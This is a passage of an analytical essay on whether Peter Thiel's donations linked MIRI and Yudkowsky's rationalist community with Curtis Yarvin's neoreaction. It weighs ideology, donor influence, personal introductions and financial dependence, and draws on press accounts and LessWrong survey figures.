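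All three are interested in intelligence, but they draw different lessons from it. Yudkowsky mainly fears a mind that is far more intelligent than any human and wants the wrong things. Anyone who takes this fear seriously has reason to be wary of a brilliant ruler whom the public can't remove. Yarvin wanted such a ruler and trusted the shareholders to dismiss him if he did badly.

Distrust of institutions is even more widespread. Reason's *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?* reports that Thiel and Yarvin both blame progressive political correctness for the decline of technology, education and government. Yudkowsky made his career outside the universities, which Sandifer holds against him and Thiel probably liked. But Robinson, who edits a left-wing magazine, told Sandifer that Yarvin's account of what is wrong with society matches about 30% of what he hears from Noam Chomsky. Pein wrote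 that he, Thiel and Jimmy Carter all agree that Americans don't live in a functioning democracy, but sharing that view doesn't make Pein a neoreactionary.

There is better evidence that Thiel was interested in Yarvin's own subject. According to Murdoch, a class Thiel taught at Stanford in 2011 discussed whether starting a country was anything like starting a company, which is close to the central question of neocameralism. In a lecture there the next year, he called a startup "basically structured as a monarchy". The Baffler quotes this as an example of Yarvin's thinking but concedes that Thiel never said dictatorship would suit society at large.

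Murdoch quotes more of the lecture, including Thiel's warning that a pure dictatorship can't attract employees and his preference for a founder who "remains far from all-powerful". The wording comes from notes by Blake Masters and may not be exactly Thiel's. Still, the class and the lecture came shortly before the likely date of the Tlon investment and make it more believable that someone at his firm found Yarvin's politics attractive or at least no obstacle. There is no similar evidence for his funding of the institute, because an AI charity's work didn't address his questions about how to run a country.

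Agreement between Thiel and Yarvin may also have an older cause. Murdoch thinks neoreaction and Silicon Valley overlap mostly because people who were already libertarians arrived at similar conclusions. One likely source was Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a radical libertarian who argued that kings plan further ahead than elected politicians. The Bulwark credits Hoppe with helping to turn Yarvin toward monarchy. In 2016 Hoppe's Property and Freedom Society listed Thiel on its program, but after the listing became public, a spokesperson announced that he wouldn't attend.

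Thiel's associates told Reason that he doesn't consider himself a neoreactionary. People close to him would say that whether or not it was true, but it fits a remark he reportedly made in 2017 at a party for his student newspaper's thirtieth anniversary. According to Murdoch, Thiel told a former editor that Yarvin was "interesting" but "crazy" and would "lecture you for an hour". Thiel also reportedly said at the party that his apology for *The Diversity Myth* had been for the media, so he wasn't being especially guarded.

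Yudkowsky's statements are more direct evidence against the charge that the institute shared an ideology with neoreactionaries. He told Harper's in 2015, "We're part of the continuation of the Enlightenment". Neoreactionaries call their movement the Dark Enlightenment because they think the original one was a mistake. Yudkowsky's description fits what he had been writing since before Yarvin had a blog, which makes it less likely to be insincere.

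### Whether the money changed what the recipients said

A funder's influence would show in the terms of the gifts, the control of the organization or its publications. The only known conditions on Thiel's gifts to the institute required other donors to give before he matched them. He advised the institute but did not sit on its board in 2014, the one year for which the list of directors is clear. Even if his gifts had secret terms, the institute didn't follow his preferences very closely. In 2007 he wanted free countries to speed up, but by 2011 the institute's staff were reluctant even to publish technical work that might help someone build general AI.

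MIRI has since moved far from Thiel's views and now campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development. This is good evidence that his money bought no lasting control. It is weaker evidence that he had no influence while he was donating, because an organization can keep a donor happy for a decade and change course after he leaves.

Torres would object that the quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky is smaller than it looks. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres describes them as two schools within one movement. Both imagine a future in which people are digital and immortal and have colonized space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

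People sympathetic to AI safety usually reply that Yudkowsky wants to stop the research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, so a label that covers both men explains little. Torres is right about the history, since Yudkowsky began as a transhumanist who wanted rapid progress, but the label fails as an account of the two men's politics. Both may hope for the same benefits from AI, yet they disagree about whether to build it because Yudkowsky expects it to kill people.

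Thiel's money might also have made the institute's followers friendlier to neoreaction, even if its staff's views never changed. The LessWrong surveys that Murdoch compiled are a rough check on this, since they cover the last years of Thiel's gifts.

| Survey | Respondents | Reactionary or neoreactionary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 29 | 1.9% |
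| 2016 | 3,060 | 28 | 0.9% |

The share of survey respondents who identified as reactionary or neoreactionary fell. The survey changed its wording from "reactionary" to "neoreactionary", responding was voluntary, and some neoreactionaries may have left for their own blogs. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a donor was drawing the forum toward Yarvin.

They also answer part of Duncan's charge. One LessWrong reader in forty called himself a reactionary, probably a larger share than on most internet forums about reasoning and computers, so the community did contain some affection for autocracy. But readers who complained in 2016 that the site was too tolerant of neoreaction far outnumbered the neoreactionaries. Their complaint was partly fair. LessWrong chose to debate almost anything politely, which didn't require Thiel's money, and this gave neoreactionaries a better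 hearing than they got elsewhere.

Influence on Yarvin is just as hard to find. He had published his doctrine by 2008, including a proposal to retire the entire civil service on full pay, and he wrote less once Tlon had investors. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration argued in March 2025 that Americans were living by ideas Thiel had "seeded many years ago", and cited Yarvin's corporate state as an example. Money from Thiel's firm helped Yarvin earn a living, but it was for software development.

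The Bulwark offers a more convincing explanation of how the ideas spread. It quotes Yarvin's view that they circulate mostly through political staffers "who swim in this very online soup", and adds that he had not met Musk as of January 2025. It credits Yarvin with creating a "permission structure", justifications that let people change their views and still feel reasonable. On this account, investors who already disliked progressives and regulators found in his blog a respectable-sounding reason to support Trump. Thiel's fame may have encouraged some of them to read it, but his friendship with Yarvin would have done so just as effectively as his firm's money.

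### Whether Thiel brought the two circles together

Of the three possible links, an introduction is the easiest to document, because witnesses can confirm a meeting. But Yarvin and the rationalists did not need Thiel to introduce them. The Bulwark describes Yarvin as a "prolific commenter" on Overcoming Bias before he started his own blog in 2007, at least six years before Tlon received any money from Founders Fund. Thiel was already donating to the institute when Yarvin began commenting, but the blog's comments were open to anyone.

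Rationalists have often explained the overlap by the kind of person both blogs attracted. Some contrarian programmers enjoyed reading both Yudkowsky on reasoning and Yarvin on monarchy, and a few linked from one site to the other. This explanation is plausible, and the overlap would have happened with or without a common patron. But it leaves out that Yarvin gained clever readers from a blog that other people had built.

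Thiel's funding came closest to bringing the two groups together in 2009, when the Seasteading Institute invited Yarvin to its conference. The institute's founder, Patri Friedman, had ties to both groups, so the event would have introduced them, largely at Thiel's expense. According to Murdoch, another speaker complained about Yarvin's blog and the institute withdrew the invitation, citing his "gratuitous personal attacks" rather than his opinions. It also expressed some sadness at the conflict, because so few people were writing about competition between governments.

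The other cases connect people to Thiel but not to each other. John Burnham planned to mine asteroids when he took Thiel's fellowship at 18, according to The Baffler, and ended up building Yarvin's network. He could have met Yarvin through people around Thiel, but he had no known role in the institute. At the 2017 party, Thiel offered to arrange a meeting between Yarvin and a student journalist at his old newspaper, which shows he was willing to make introductions for Yarvin, at least to young conservatives.

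The DeepMind founders met Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) personally credits Yudkowsky with connecting them. It also reproduces a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, listing his help with DeepMind's funding among his reasons. Yudkowsky's contact with Thiel thus had an effect, unrelated to Yarvin, that Yudkowsky now regrets and Thiel presumably welcomes.

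Gebru recalls that more than ten years before the Truthdig event, someone who had attended an effective altruism conference told her that Thiel had been the keynote speaker. He reportedly told the audience that AI was the most important thing to work on if they wanted to save the world. The story is secondhand, but it is consistent with his donations at the time. If it's accurate, Thiel helped promote the cause whose followers he now calls servants of the Antichrist.

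Anissimov, whom the institute employed for nine years, is the best example of a person who belonged to both circles. He could have discovered Yarvin through blogs, as others did, and no evidence shows that Thiel or his money played a part. Thiel was still one of MIRI's main donors when Yudkowsky publicly disowned More Right, which Anissimov and his friends had started.

Alexander's case is harder to judge. Sandifer calls him a "gateway to outright fascist ideas" and dismisses his refutation of neoreaction as "ridiculously bogged down in tiny details". His defenders can point out that few people had answered Yarvin at such length. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attacks Yarvin's later politics but credits the early blog with "genuinely interesting speculations". Both descriptions of Alexander can be true, because a writer who refutes an idea fairly and at length also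 signals to thousands of readers that it is worth refuting. Whatever effect he had came from his blog's large readership, without funding from Thiel.

Sandifer's book drew many replies from Yudkowsky's readers, and she collected some of them in Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*. One was a serious review by someone who didn't enjoy the book, and she praised its effort to understand her. Others tried to imitate the book's style. The readers in these examples mostly responded to her as a literary critic, which is reasonable, since little of her argument is about the money.

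### Respectability and dependence without agreement

The critics could make a better argument than shared ideology. Money can help a person's ideas spread, or make a recipient cautious, even if donor and recipient agree about nothing.

Talking Points Memo's *Thiel, Silicon Valley and the Rise of Tech Neo-Reaction* treats Thiel's ideas as half-baked, and argues that the ideas of men like him "don't have to be right or sensible or even coherent" because they have the money. The Baffler compares him with the Koch brothers, the industrialists who spent decades funding libertarian groups, and warns that wealthy backers can persuade many people to accept ideas that once seemed crazy. Neither argument depends on Yudkowsky having agreed with Yarvin. An institute that accepts Thiel's money makes him look like he cares about the survival of humanity, and some of that reputation may pass to the other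 people he supports.

The Singularity Institute gained more respectability from Thiel than it gave him, because it was obscure and he was famous. In 2011 its staff cited his support to Karnofsky as an endorsement, which makes it harder for the institute, now called MIRI, to claim that his gifts were only money. But his approval of the institute doesn't imply that it approved of him, still less of Yarvin, whose company had no outside investors yet.

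Yudkowsky and MIRI don't seem to have answered the charge about Thiel's money at any length. Yudkowsky defended MIRI's dealings with Epstein by saying that a nonprofit can't investigate every possible donor in advance. That defense wouldn't work for Thiel, because the institute went on taking his gifts for more than five years after his essay on freedom and democracy became notorious in 2009. A better defense is that the gifts paid for research on AI, and that a charity which refused money from everyone with objectionable politics would do less of its work. Many charities operate on this principle, but it is harder to accept when one donor supplies a quarter of the budget.

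Dependence is therefore the critics' strongest point about the years around 2010. A small staff who know that one man covers their salaries don't need to be told not to annoy him. The most likely effect would have been silence about his politics, and no one from the institute is known to have publicly criticized the Cato Unbound essay while he was a donor. This proves little, since charities rarely comment on their donors' opinions and the essay had nothing to do with AI. The staff disagreed with him openly about AI, which was the subject they worked on.

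Gebru describes a broader kind of dependence. She told the Truthdig audience that a decade earlier she could ignore people who worried about superhuman AI, because they were on the fringe of her field. By the time she wrote the paper with Torres, they were at the forefront of its funding, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Researchers in that position have a reason to describe their work in the funders' terms, whether or not they share the funders' beliefs. If she is right, money can make a field look more united than it is, and a shared funder is even weaker evidence of shared ideology.
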